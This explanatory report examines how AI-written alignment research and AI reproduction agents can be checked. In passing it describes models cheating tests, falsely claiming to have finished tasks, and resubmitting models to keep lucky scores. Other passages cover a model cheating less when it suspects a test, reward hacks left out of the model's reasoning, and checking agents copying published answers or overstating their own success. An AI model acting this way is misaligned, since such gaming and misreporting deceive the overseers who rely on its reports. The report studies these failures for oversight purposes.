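Running the code exposes missing files, missing dependencies and folders that exist only on the author's computer. This tests the released package more than the research. In Anthropic's August study, an agent got a score only if its code had trained a model, so the code behind every score had already run. If someone else could not run it, the most likely cause would be something the release left out.

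A checker who compares the output with the paper will also notice numbers that the author mistyped, copied from an older run or made up. CycleResearcher can invent experimental results, and the checker would find no code behind them.

Someone who reruns the code will not notice a mistake in it, such as counting blank replies as honest, because every rerun gives the same wrong number.

A rerun can confirm a number that no experiment produced. In one AutoSOTA project, the reported numbers were hard-coded, so a checker who only compared the printed output with the paper would have recorded a perfect match. A simple precaution is to rerun the code with a different random seed. A score that depends on training should change slightly, so one that stays the same to the last digit deserves a closer look.

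### Comparing the code with the paper

Comparing the code with the paper can reveal that the code uses a different technique or dataset from the one described, or a setting the paper doesn't disclose. It can also reveal leaked test data, which a rerun would miss.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. Chen and colleagues measured instruction-following with IFEval, a public benchmark, but they used 200 of its prompts and covered only 20 of its 25 types of instruction. For benchmarks that took too long to score, they used a subset or a different judge model. They disclose these changes in an appendix, but a checker who downloaded the standard benchmarks would probably get different scores and might wrongly blame the training method.

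Persuasive write-ups make the comparison harder. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. Automated graders marked some solutions as cheating, and peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders because the model's account seemed honest. In fact, the numbers the model reported differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

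Code can also match the paper exactly and still run a bad experiment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give an example involving scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A research agent might save its test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test sees that name, it can tell that it is being tested. The code would still do what the agent's paper describes and give the same result on every run, but the result would reveal little about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

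A match between code and paper also does not show how many other methods the agent tried first, which can matter more than any bug.

### The best of 150 scores

Suppose that an agent tries 150 training methods that are all equally good, each with a true score of 60 out of 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 points pushes each measured score up or down, and the agent reports the highest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 150 scores lies on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the truth:

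expected best score = 60 + (2.65 × 2) = 65.3

The excess would be between 3.9 and 7.2 points in 95% of such searches, so the agent would almost always appear to have found an outstanding method even though all the methods are equally good.

What a checker finds depends on what she changes:

| What the checker does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeats the run with the original seed and test questions | 65.3 |
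| Uses new seeds, when all the noise comes from training | 60 |
| Uses new seeds, when half the variance comes from the test questions | About 62.7 |
| Uses new seeds and new test questions | 60 |

If luck inflated a method's score, repeating the original run reproduces exactly the same inflated score. Retraining with new seeds removes the luck that came from training, but the method may also have scored well because the test questions happened to suit it, and only testing on new questions removes that luck.

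One new run is not enough, because it is noisy too and could easily score anywhere from 56 to 64. The average of 16 runs would usually fall within a point of the true average. The 16 runs would take eight GPU-hours if each trained for half an hour, as in the August study.

Luck inflates the best score most when all the methods are equally good. If the methods' true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best measured score would be about 11.9 points above the average method's. Only about 2.4 of those points would be luck, and the rest would be real. Luck could therefore add little to the best score in a real search. Telling good methods from lucky ones requires running the same method several times, because a chart of all the scores doesn't separate them.

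Chen and colleagues trained each human researcher's idea with three random seeds, which should reduce the noise in the human scores they compare with the agents' best. Some of the August agents resubmitted unchanged models because they could keep the highest of several noisy scores. With noise of 2 points, an agent that scores one model five times and keeps the best result gains 2.3 points on average without changing the model.

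How much a test on new data proves depends on how different the new data are. In their hidden benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested power seeking on unseen games from the collection the agents were already working on, hallucination on a different dataset, and prompt injection in a new setting where the model uses tools. A gain on unseen games suggests that the method did not simply fit the original games, but it may still depend on features that all the games in the collection share.

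The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose a method to test on larger models and in the Petri audits. They picked the one with the highest hidden score among the leading methods on the leaderboard. This selection slightly inflates that score too, for the same reason as with the best of 150. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the hidden benchmark as a validation set for this choice, and Petri as the real test.

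Checkers can also keep the data and change the analysis. In the papers Brodeur and colleagues checked this way, more than a quarter of the significant estimates lost significance or changed sign. But a result can hold up under new seeds, prompts and analyses even if the experiment measured the wrong thing.

### Measuring the right property

Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating something it knows to be false when pressured. They treat lying at a user's request as a different mechanism, and they chose a hidden benchmark that, like the others, tests lying under pressure. Even a perfect replication would therefore support the claim that the model lies less under pressure, but not that it is honest in general.

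Before the researchers accepted a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were correct and that the test brought out the intended behaviour. Reading 25 examples will expose a badly broken benchmark. But if a fault affects one example in 20, a random sample of 25 will miss it about 28% of the time.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. When peralice added a line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, a benchmark that a model recognises without being told could produce the same low cheating rate on every rerun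 while the model cheats elsewhere.

A better test would be hard for a model to tell apart from ordinary work. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues took a more modest step and rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. They also rejected methods that made it refuse harmless requests more often, which can also raise a safety score without making the model more useful or honest.

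### Why reviewers may miss agents' errors

The gap between a measure and the property it stands for is central to the argument of Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align their successors. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is confident and wrong, people may deploy a dangerous model.

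Bowkis and colleagues call some of the work behind such an assessment "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Other tasks are "fuzzy", because nobody can fully specify what a good answer looks like. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. The paper is concerned with "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a more capable model and combining dozens of related results into a single probability.

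Scientists have often misjudged such questions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Most fields can tolerate such mistakes because later work corrects them. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone has deployed a misaligned model.

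Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it would be worse with agents, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose drafts contain two types of error in equal numbers, and reviewers catch 90% of one type and 20% of the other. After review, eight out of nine remaining errors are of the type reviewers usually miss. Training an agent to produce work that reviewers approve of has a similar effect, and a second reviewer who misses the same errors adds little protection.

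Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, like the revealing file name. They can produce more papers than anyone has time to read properly, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Correlated errors are the hardest problem to spot in any single paper. Agents built on one model share its weights and training data, and their papers may share assumptions. Suppose the odds of a new model scheming start out even, and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same piece of evidence, together they halve the odds only once, and the probability is 33%. A checker could rerun all ten successfully without learning which figure is right.

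The argument is mostly theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether agents' errors are harder to find than people's. They do cite evidence that models cut corners on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. That is encouraging, but peralice's experiment is a reason to ask whether models behave as well when they don't suspect a test.

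An agent that deliberately sabotaged its research might be able to pass every check described here. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside to focus on unintended errors.

### Which errors a benchmark or a rerun can correct

Chen and colleagues answer this argument by accepting that an automated researcher can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets its errors pass, but they say that in their study they used benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix works. An agent cannot raise its score on a fixed set of questions by writing a more convincing paper.

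This is a good reply for the narrow claim that a method raises certain scores. Reruns strengthen it, because a false number won't appear when someone else runs the code, even if every reader believed it. For numerical claims, a rerun is therefore a direct defence against the pressure to please reviewers.

People still make judgements before and after the scoring. They chose the benchmarks and read the sample of 25 examples, and they have to decide what a higher score means. In some benchmarks an AI judge grades the answers, so its mistakes also affect the score. In the August study, the deception method at the top of the leaderboard did no better in the Petri audit than one near the middle, which suggests that a higher score may not mean a better method.

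Different claims about the invented deception study would need different kinds of correction:

| Claim | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| The deception score fell from 40% to 15% | A rerun of the original code |
| This method is better than the others the team tried | New seeds and new prompts for several methods |
| Models trained this way lie less under pressure | Other tests of the same behaviour, on other models |
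| Models trained this way are honest | Judgement about which tests matter, as well as more tests |
| The next model is safe to deploy | Judgement about how a large body of related evidence fits together |

The work by Chen and colleagues mostly falls in the upper half of this table. They describe their benchmarks as proxies for how deployed models misbehave, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The progress they report is on failures that researchers can already measure, so it conflicts less than it first appears to with the other paper's warning about relying on agents where researchers can't measure failures.

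Reruns may miss more as agents take on more of the work. At present, people usually design the measures and agents try to improve scores on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A subtle flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that used it, and rerunning the studies would reproduce the flaw.

### Trajectories as evidence

A trajectory can reveal things that a rerun won't, such as the 149 attempts the agent left out of its paper. But the reasoning in a trajectory is the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached an answer.

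Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how training can make this worse. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

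Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. However, the run was small, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a production model.

To convert the percentages to counts, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% increase applies to them directly. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

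Commands and outputs are better evidence than reasoning if a system outside the agent's control records them. If an agent resubmits the same model, a log of submitted files will show it, whatever the agent writes. Such a log would catch the 26 resubmission cases in the August study. The eight cases in which an agent tried to disguise a banned plan are harder to detect because the monitor has to work out what the agent intended, and the clearest evidence of intent is usually in the reasoning.

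Chen and colleagues suggest training research agents to be easier to monitor, so that their reasoning reveals more of what they do. Google's result is a reason for caution, because a reward or penalty that depends on the reasoning can change what the model writes without improving how it behaves.

### Why computer-checked proofs are different

Mathematicians have a stronger check: proof assistants such as Lean, which verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), fewer than half of the 722 came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn did.

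A reader still has to make sure that Lean checked the right statement. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript by OpenAI's model gives a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question posed in 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind that could make it accept a false proof.

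These checks resemble comparing an alignment paper with its code, but once a reader has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended theorem and that Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is settled. It does not depend on a random seed or a sample of test questions, and nobody needs to test it again on a larger model. A successful rerun of an alignment experiment shows only what one program produced from one set of data, while the paper's claim is usually about how models will behave in situations that the data do not include.

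## How AI agents check papers and how accurate they are

Several research groups have built AI agents that test published results much as a data editor's students do. These agents are already good at rerunning well-prepared code. They do much worse when the code or the trained model is missing, and they sometimes make errors such as copying the reported result from the paper they are supposed to test.

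### One check from start to finish

A full check has seven steps: extracting the claims, setting the target and tolerance, building the software environment, running the code, comparing the output with the paper, tracing each number to the run that produced it, and reporting the result. Most of these steps were also part of ReAgent's audit of the AutoSOTA projects.

Someone should set the target before the agent starts, or the agent can settle for an easier one. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 machine learning papers and chose, for each, the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported the paper's central claim. The target for one image recognition paper was 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite photographs.

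Running a paper's code can be difficult. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes packages in which one script needs a file that another creates, but the order for running them isn't documented. Other scripts only display a figure on the screen, which leaves no file to compare. In the PaperRepro system, one agent works out the order and installs the software. Another edits copies of the scripts so that they save every result to a file, and runs them. Separate agents then score the paper from the saved files, so that pages of error messages don't interfere with their judgement.

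Xu and Yang, who reran the political science papers described earlier, gave the language model a smaller role. It reads error messages and chooses what to try next, but fixed programs do all the calculations, so the same package always gives the same numbers. If too few coefficients match the paper, the system makes up to three rounds of repairs. When a new kind of failure recurs, the researchers add a rule for it to the next version.

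One test case was a study of vote buying in Colombia, which had 25 scripts and reported 35 coefficients in its main tables. The system matched 31 of the coefficients. The other four depended on a survey file that was missing from the public package because of access restrictions. The process took less than four minutes, including some extra statistical tests.

### Rerunning, retraining and rewriting

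A paper is harder to check when its authors release less. If they release the code, the data and the trained model, the agent only has to run the code. It has to repeat the training if the trained model is missing, and write the program from the paper's description if the code is missing.

Two older benchmarks tested the ends of this range. CORE-Bench, from 2024, asks agents to rerun supplied code from 90 papers whose results are known to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent at first scored 19% on the hardest version and that a later one reached 51%. Salunkhe and colleagues now consider the benchmark effectively saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish good agents from better ones.

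Some of the high scores may come from looking up answers. On CORE-Bench's 28 social science papers, Alizadeh and colleagues found that two recent agents answered every question correctly when they could see the papers' titles and authors' names, but 88.9% and 76.5% when they couldn't.

In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. Alizadeh and colleagues cite scores of 27% for the best early agent and 41% for human experts. The agent's score comes from a model several generations old, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

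Salunkhe and colleagues covered all three levels with papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They gave four agents one attempt at each paper, with a budget of GPU time sized to the experiment:

| Task | What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS papers | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, data and trained model | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
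| Rewrite | Data but no code | 13% | 5 of 33 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on the first two tasks and Muse Spark 1.2 on the third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote only four papers successfully, and the difference between its success rates for rerunning and rewriting is too large to be chance. The difference between its rates for rerunning and retraining could be chance. If its three rates are weighted by how common each kind of paper is, it would reproduce about 30% of the conference's testable papers. Even that may be too high, because the benchmark favours cheap experiments.

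The other two agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates come from cheaper models and probably understate what the strongest agents can do. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from social science, where most analyses need far less computation.

An agent that had only the published write-up of Anthropic's August deception method would have to rewrite the code to reproduce it. If Anthropic released the saved code, the agent could use it to rerun the training.

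The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their allotted time on average. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing, the four agents made 48 attempts, used 6.2% of the available time and reproduced one result. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the whole method without checking any part against a number in the paper. Telling agents to test each part first might prevent this mistake, but giving them more computing time would not.

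In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be an agent's mistake, ordinary variation between training runs, or an error in the paper.

The choice of papers also affects the success rate when agents write missing code. *REPA*, a system for rebuilding text-classification experiments, succeeded on eight of ten papers with GPT-4o, a much older model. Its developers describe the ten as a favourable, well-documented set.

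### How well an AI grader agreed with people

Salunkhe and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the runs. The model read the logs and saved files, and recalculated results when the logs were inconclusive. Three people then divided the same 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The model and the human graders agreed on which runs had reproduced the result with an F1 score of 0.82.

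F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the runs the grader passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of the runs people passed that the grader also passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The grader passed 73 runs. If the people had also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both passed about 60 of the same runs and each passed about 13 that the other failed. They would then agree on about 93% of all runs, but most of the runs they agreed on would be obvious failures, which F1 ignores.

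The agents' verdicts on their own work were much less reliable. They claimed success in 128 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, while the grader found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader found 27. A person or system other than the agent that did the rerun should therefore decide whether it worked.

### Results in social science

Strong agents can rerun most social science code that is in good order. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two agents anonymised packages from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% right and often stopped at missing add-ons or file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers.

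The rates for whole papers were lower, at 78.0% and 35.8%, because one wrong answer was enough to fail a paper. Each paper had about four questions, and an agent that is right 93.4% of the time on each of four unrelated questions gets all four right only 76% of the time.

These conditions were favourable because, except for ten questions with missing materials, the researchers kept only results that were identical in three manual runs.

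Agents do worse when they have to judge a whole paper. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) contains 112 social science papers, some with serious problems, and compares an agent's verdict, a score from 1 to 4, with an expert report. The best early agent matched the experts 36.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 21.9% over the strongest earlier system. If that system was the one with 36.6%, the new system's accuracy would be about 45%, which is too low for a journal to rely on without a human reviewer.

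*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild an analysis without the original code. It used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. One language model summarised the methods without the results, and another blanked out every number in the tables. The agent received the summary, the blank tables and the data, and had to write a program to fill in the tables.

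The best agent, GPT-5.4 in an open-source program called OpenCode, got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, and more than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original estimate's margin of error. Those figures exclude the roughly 14% of coefficients it failed to produce. If those count as failures, the share within the margin of error is closer to 70%.

Matching a coefficient's direction is a weak test, since guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68% of coefficients. At most about a fifth of papers earned the top grade, which requires most numbers to be within 2% of the originals.

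The software around the model greatly affected its accuracy. GPT-5.4 got the direction right only 75% of the time when it ran in different software. A journal that changes the software would therefore have to measure the accuracy again.

### Results for software artifacts

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table in a research paper from that paper's package. Anyone can then read and run the script without AI. With GPT-5.1, Artisan succeeded on 44 of 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers, compared with 14 for a simpler agent using the same model. Of the 44 successful scripts, 24 reproduced the results as fully as possible and 20 started from saved raw data.

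The scripts also helped Baek and Pradel find 20 inconsistencies between papers and packages, in 13 of the 23 papers. All 13 had earned a badge for reusable materials, which does not require evaluators to reproduce the results. The researchers reported the 16 inconsistencies that were not just rounding errors to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14. This is some of the strongest evidence that checking agents can help find errors in published tables, although a person still had to decide whether each mismatch was a real fault.

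Artisan also shows how a helpful agent can hide a fault in a paper's code. In one package, the code saved raw p-values, although the paper reported values adjusted for multiple tests. When the system reported a mismatch, the agent added the adjustment and passed. That suits a researcher who wants a working script, but a data editor would want to know that the original code gave the wrong numbers. A checking agent should therefore report its first result as well as its final one.

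Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated badge awards in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*. Their agent, ArtifactCopilot, chose the same badge level as human reviewers for 70.56% of 60 packages. When it awarded the badge for working code, human reviewers agreed 98.55% of the time, but it withheld that badge from about 29% of the packages that deserved it. A conference could fairly safely accept the working-code badges it awards and have people check the packages it rejects.

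Much of the difficulty came from unclear criteria. When two of the researchers applied draft criteria to 24 packages, they chose the same badge only 54% of the time. After they clarified the criteria, their agreement on the 60 test packages was high. Three general coding agents were also 11 to 28 percentage points more accurate with detailed criteria and step-by-step instructions than with the official badge policy alone. The criteria specify, for example, that output stored in the package does not count as evidence that the code works.

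These results apply only partly to alignment research. Baek and Pradel excluded papers that needed GPUs, relied on commercial models or gave different numbers on each run. Those criteria would rule out most of the experiments in Anthropic's two studies.

### Reading the code without running it

An agent can also look for problems by reading the paper and code, which avoids the GPU time. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,149 machine learning papers. The answer key was 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after trying to use the work in those papers. Each agent listed up to ten likely problems without seeing those reports.

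The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the papers from ICLR 2026. This measure is lenient, because a finding could count as related if it concerned the right part of the code but the wrong fault. Of the individual problems, the agent found something related to 58.1% and identified 25.4% exactly.

Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.5%, which is how often the agent still reported a known problem after the authors had fixed it in the code. The rate doesn't include the agent's other mistaken warnings. Every paper in the sample also had at least one real problem, so the study can't show how often the agent would flag sound work. In the AutoSOTA audit, researchers labeled 68 projects as sound, and ReAgent wrongly flagged 16 of them.

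Reading is therefore useful for telling authors what to fix before they release a package, since a mistaken warning wastes only a few minutes of their time, but it is weak grounds for rejecting a paper. More than half of the reported problems involved code that runs but uses the wrong set-up, and agents were better at spotting failures that were more visible than these.

### Copying the answer

A checking agent that can see the expected number may copy it. Ten of Alizadeh and colleagues' questions could not be answered because data or code were missing. When Claude Code and Codex had only the package, both recognised all ten as unanswerable in every run. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the published number from the text.

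The researchers then asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the ten questions fell further, to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, no worse than when it had the paper but not this request. Access to the paper therefore seems to have affected Claude Code more than the wording of the request did. Ten questions are too few to measure either effect precisely.

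An obvious way to stop agents from copying the published results is to hide them. Kohler and colleagues blanked the tables, kept the paper out of the agent's workspace and searched the agent's code for typed-in answers. Partial measures are easy to get around. In Artisan's tests, where the agents had the paper, some extracted the tables from the PDF, some inferred the hidden numbers from the surrounding text, and one downloaded a preprint. A checking agent should have no access to the published results or the web, and a separate program should compare its results with the published ones.

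A milder version of the problem can affect agents that choose their own analysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compares language models' reanalyses with those of human analysts. If a model's estimates are closer to the published ones, that may be because it followed the paper's approach more narrowly, not because it was more accurate. Agreement with a paper is good evidence in a rerun but much weaker evidence that a finding is robust.

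### Accepting stored outputs

Packages often contain the authors' finished tables, and an agent can print one instead of running the experiment. When Baek and Pradel removed the part of Artisan that checks how a script gets its numbers, 21 of 60 scripts merely copied results, compared with 2 when the check was in place. The check is done by another language model, which in a separate test missed 3 of 30 copied results and wrongly rejected 2 of 60 genuine scripts.

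The model made some of these mistakes because it could only read the scripts. In one case, a script printed a file that its own analysis had just created, and the model mistook it for a stored file. Deleting the authors' output files before the run would remove the ambiguity, because any table that then appears must have come from the code, unless the agent found the numbers elsewhere.

This precaution does not settle how far back the check went, so the agent's report should also state where the rerun started.

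### Blaming the authors for the checker's failure

When code does not run, the cause may be the checker's computer or the agent's choices. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M2.7 failed to install the software for eight papers that came with everything needed. Five of the installations failed because the required add-ons had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem but, for one paper, built the add-on from source. Codex also failed to run some social science code, all of which people had already run successfully.

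Agents are better at noticing a difference than at explaining it. Kohler and colleagues had people review a sample of the differences that an AI system had found between the original and rebuilt analyses. The reviewers confirmed 49 of 53 as meaningful, but agreed with the system's explanation for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another 10.

Some errors come from both the paper and the agent. One paper did not mention that its data used the code 200 for Democrats, and an agent that guessed 100 got the wrong numbers. Reporting both the missing code and the wrong guess shows readers the gap in the paper without suggesting that its results were wrong.

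A checking agent needs a separate verdict for code it could not run, like ReAgent's "blocked" label. A second attempt on another machine would expose many installation problems, and a person should read the evidence before anyone accuses an author. Recording repairs also helps. ArtifactCopilot grades repairs on a scale from none needed to a change in the research method, and a package that needs a change in method cannot earn a badge for working code.

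### Different answers on different runs

The same agent can reach different results from the same paper. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers. The overall grades were fairly stable, with more than 80% of tables staying within one grade. But the same coefficient differed between two runs by more than the original margin of error in 25% to 32% of cases. ArtifactCopilot gave the same badge in all three runs for 32 of 60 packages, and three different badges for only one.

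A single run is therefore weak evidence about a borderline paper. Repeating the check and reporting how often the runs agree would show how uncertain the result is. Artisan's approach also helps because it fixes the agent's choices in a script that others can run, and Xu and Yang keep all calculations out of the language model.

Taking a majority vote of several checks improves accuracy only modestly. If three independent checks are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. The vote doesn't improve accuracy when the same ambiguity in the paper misleads all three.

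### Whether a checker shares the author's blind spots

That problem could be worse when the checking agent uses the same model as the author, as in the final review of suspected cheating in Anthropic's August study.

The evidence on whether models judge their own work leniently is mostly indirect. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the GPT model that explained errors with a Claude model, the share of errors attributed to the agents changed. This shows that the choice of judge matters, but not that a model is lenient towards its own work. Most of the studies were not designed to measure such leniency. Li and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.5 to judge all the agents, including the top-ranked one, which was built on GPT-5.5. Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this overlap by using a Claude model to grade four agents from other developers.

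Changing the model seems to change some of the errors. Kohler and colleagues found that pairs of agents gave a paper the same grade only 33% to 55% of the time. But different models can also make the same mistake. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, agents measured the wrong released file or model in 38 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 13 of these and Muse Spark 1.2, from a different company, for 15. For seven papers, the released files listed a setting that contradicted the paper, which could mislead any reader.

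A separate reviewing agent can still be useful. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents audit each step of a reanalysis. In the first round, the auditor found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious findings remained unresolved across 69 papers, and 14 of them could change the estimates. These counts don't include errors that all the agents missed.

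Adding a person does not guarantee a better check either. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models gave human teams no measurable advantage in assessing social science papers, and that teams with AI help detected fewer major errors than teams without it. The models alone reproduced 37% of papers. Newer agents are much better at rerunning code, but this doesn't show that people have become better at noticing what an agent overlooks.

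A fairly simple test could measure how much protection a second model adds. Researchers could plant known errors in alignment papers written by one model, then have that model and a different one check the papers separately. If each model missed 20% of the errors, about 4% of the errors would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, and 20% would if they missed exactly the same errors. The test should also include errors that research agents made themselves, because planted ones may be easier to find.

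## Conferences that used AI agents to check papers in 2026

At three conferences in 2026, AI agents checked papers whose faults nobody had listed in advance, whereas researchers who build a benchmark usually know the right answers before the agent starts. STAI-X, a small machine learning conference, used agents to check every accepted paper before publication. At ICML, outside organisers held a contest in which anyone could use an agent to check the accepted papers. MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, used an agent in its artifact evaluation.

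### What authors told the agents at STAI-X

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how STAI-X asked authors to complete a checklist with one row for each experimental table and figure in the main text. Each row gave the script and command that produce the result, the expected output, how far a rerun may differ from it and how long the run should take. Authors also stated whether the data were available and whether the submitted files reproduced the result, answering yes, partial or no. They had to explain any answer of partial or no, for example that the original data were confidential and the code ran only on synthetic data.

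A good README holds much of the same information, but the checklist ties it to individual results, so the agents can hold authors to each statement. The check then had seven steps:

1. A main agent listed the experimental tables and figures and gave each one to a separate checking agent.
2. The checking agent found the relevant code, compared it with the paper and the checklist, and ran what it could within 30 minutes.
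3. A verifying agent reviewed the evidence, corrected unsupported findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
4. A person approved or rejected each request before it went to the authors.
5. The authors replied in a discussion thread on GitHub and revised their files where necessary.
6. The agents tested the reply against the new files and recommended closing the issue or keeping it open.
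7. A person made the final decision.

An unresolved issue kept a paper out of the proceedings, which gave STAI-X the same kind of leverage that the AEA's data editor has.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper. Its table lists root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but the code prints 0.64 and 0.36. The author realises that the script never takes the square root, and once she adds that step, the output matches the published numbers. A checker who could not ask her might have concluded that the table was wrong rather than the code.

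### Separating the evidence from the request

A result that an agent cannot reproduce may need no action from its authors. The STAI-X agents therefore first recorded the evidence for each table or figure in three parts:

S = (E, F, M)

E stands for execution. It is "success" if the code produced new numbers or plot data, even in a reduced run, and "failed" otherwise. F lists the findings, such as missing code, missing data, an error during the run, a fault in the code, or a full run that exceeds the time limit. M records whether the output matches the paper, and is empty if the run failed. The agents compared numbers within the tolerance the authors had declared, but left every comparison of figures to a person.

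The verifying agent then made a separate decision, A, about whether the authors had to clarify or repair something:

A = q(S, D, B, P)

D is what the authors declared about that result, B is the time and computing power available for the check, and P is the conference's policy. The function q is a set of written rules that a language model applies, so it involves judgement and can give different answers on different runs. The agent first considers whether the authors' declaration explains the problem. It makes a request only if a significant problem remains and the authors can reasonably fix it.

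In two cases from the conference, the checking agent did not fully reproduce the result. In the first, the authors estimated that the full run would take five hours, far beyond the time limit, but the agent found that the core code was missing and asked for it. In the second, a demonstration covered only one city, as the authors had said it would, and the agent asked for nothing.

### What the agents found in 36 papers

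The agents checked 74 figures and 59 tables:

| Outcome of the run | Results | Authors had to act | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 85 | 17 | 68 |
| Succeeded | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 133 | 20 | 113 |

A conference that complained after every failed run would have sent 85 complaints, 68 of them unnecessary under the STAI-X rule. It would also have missed three results whose code ran but gave mismatched or incomplete output.

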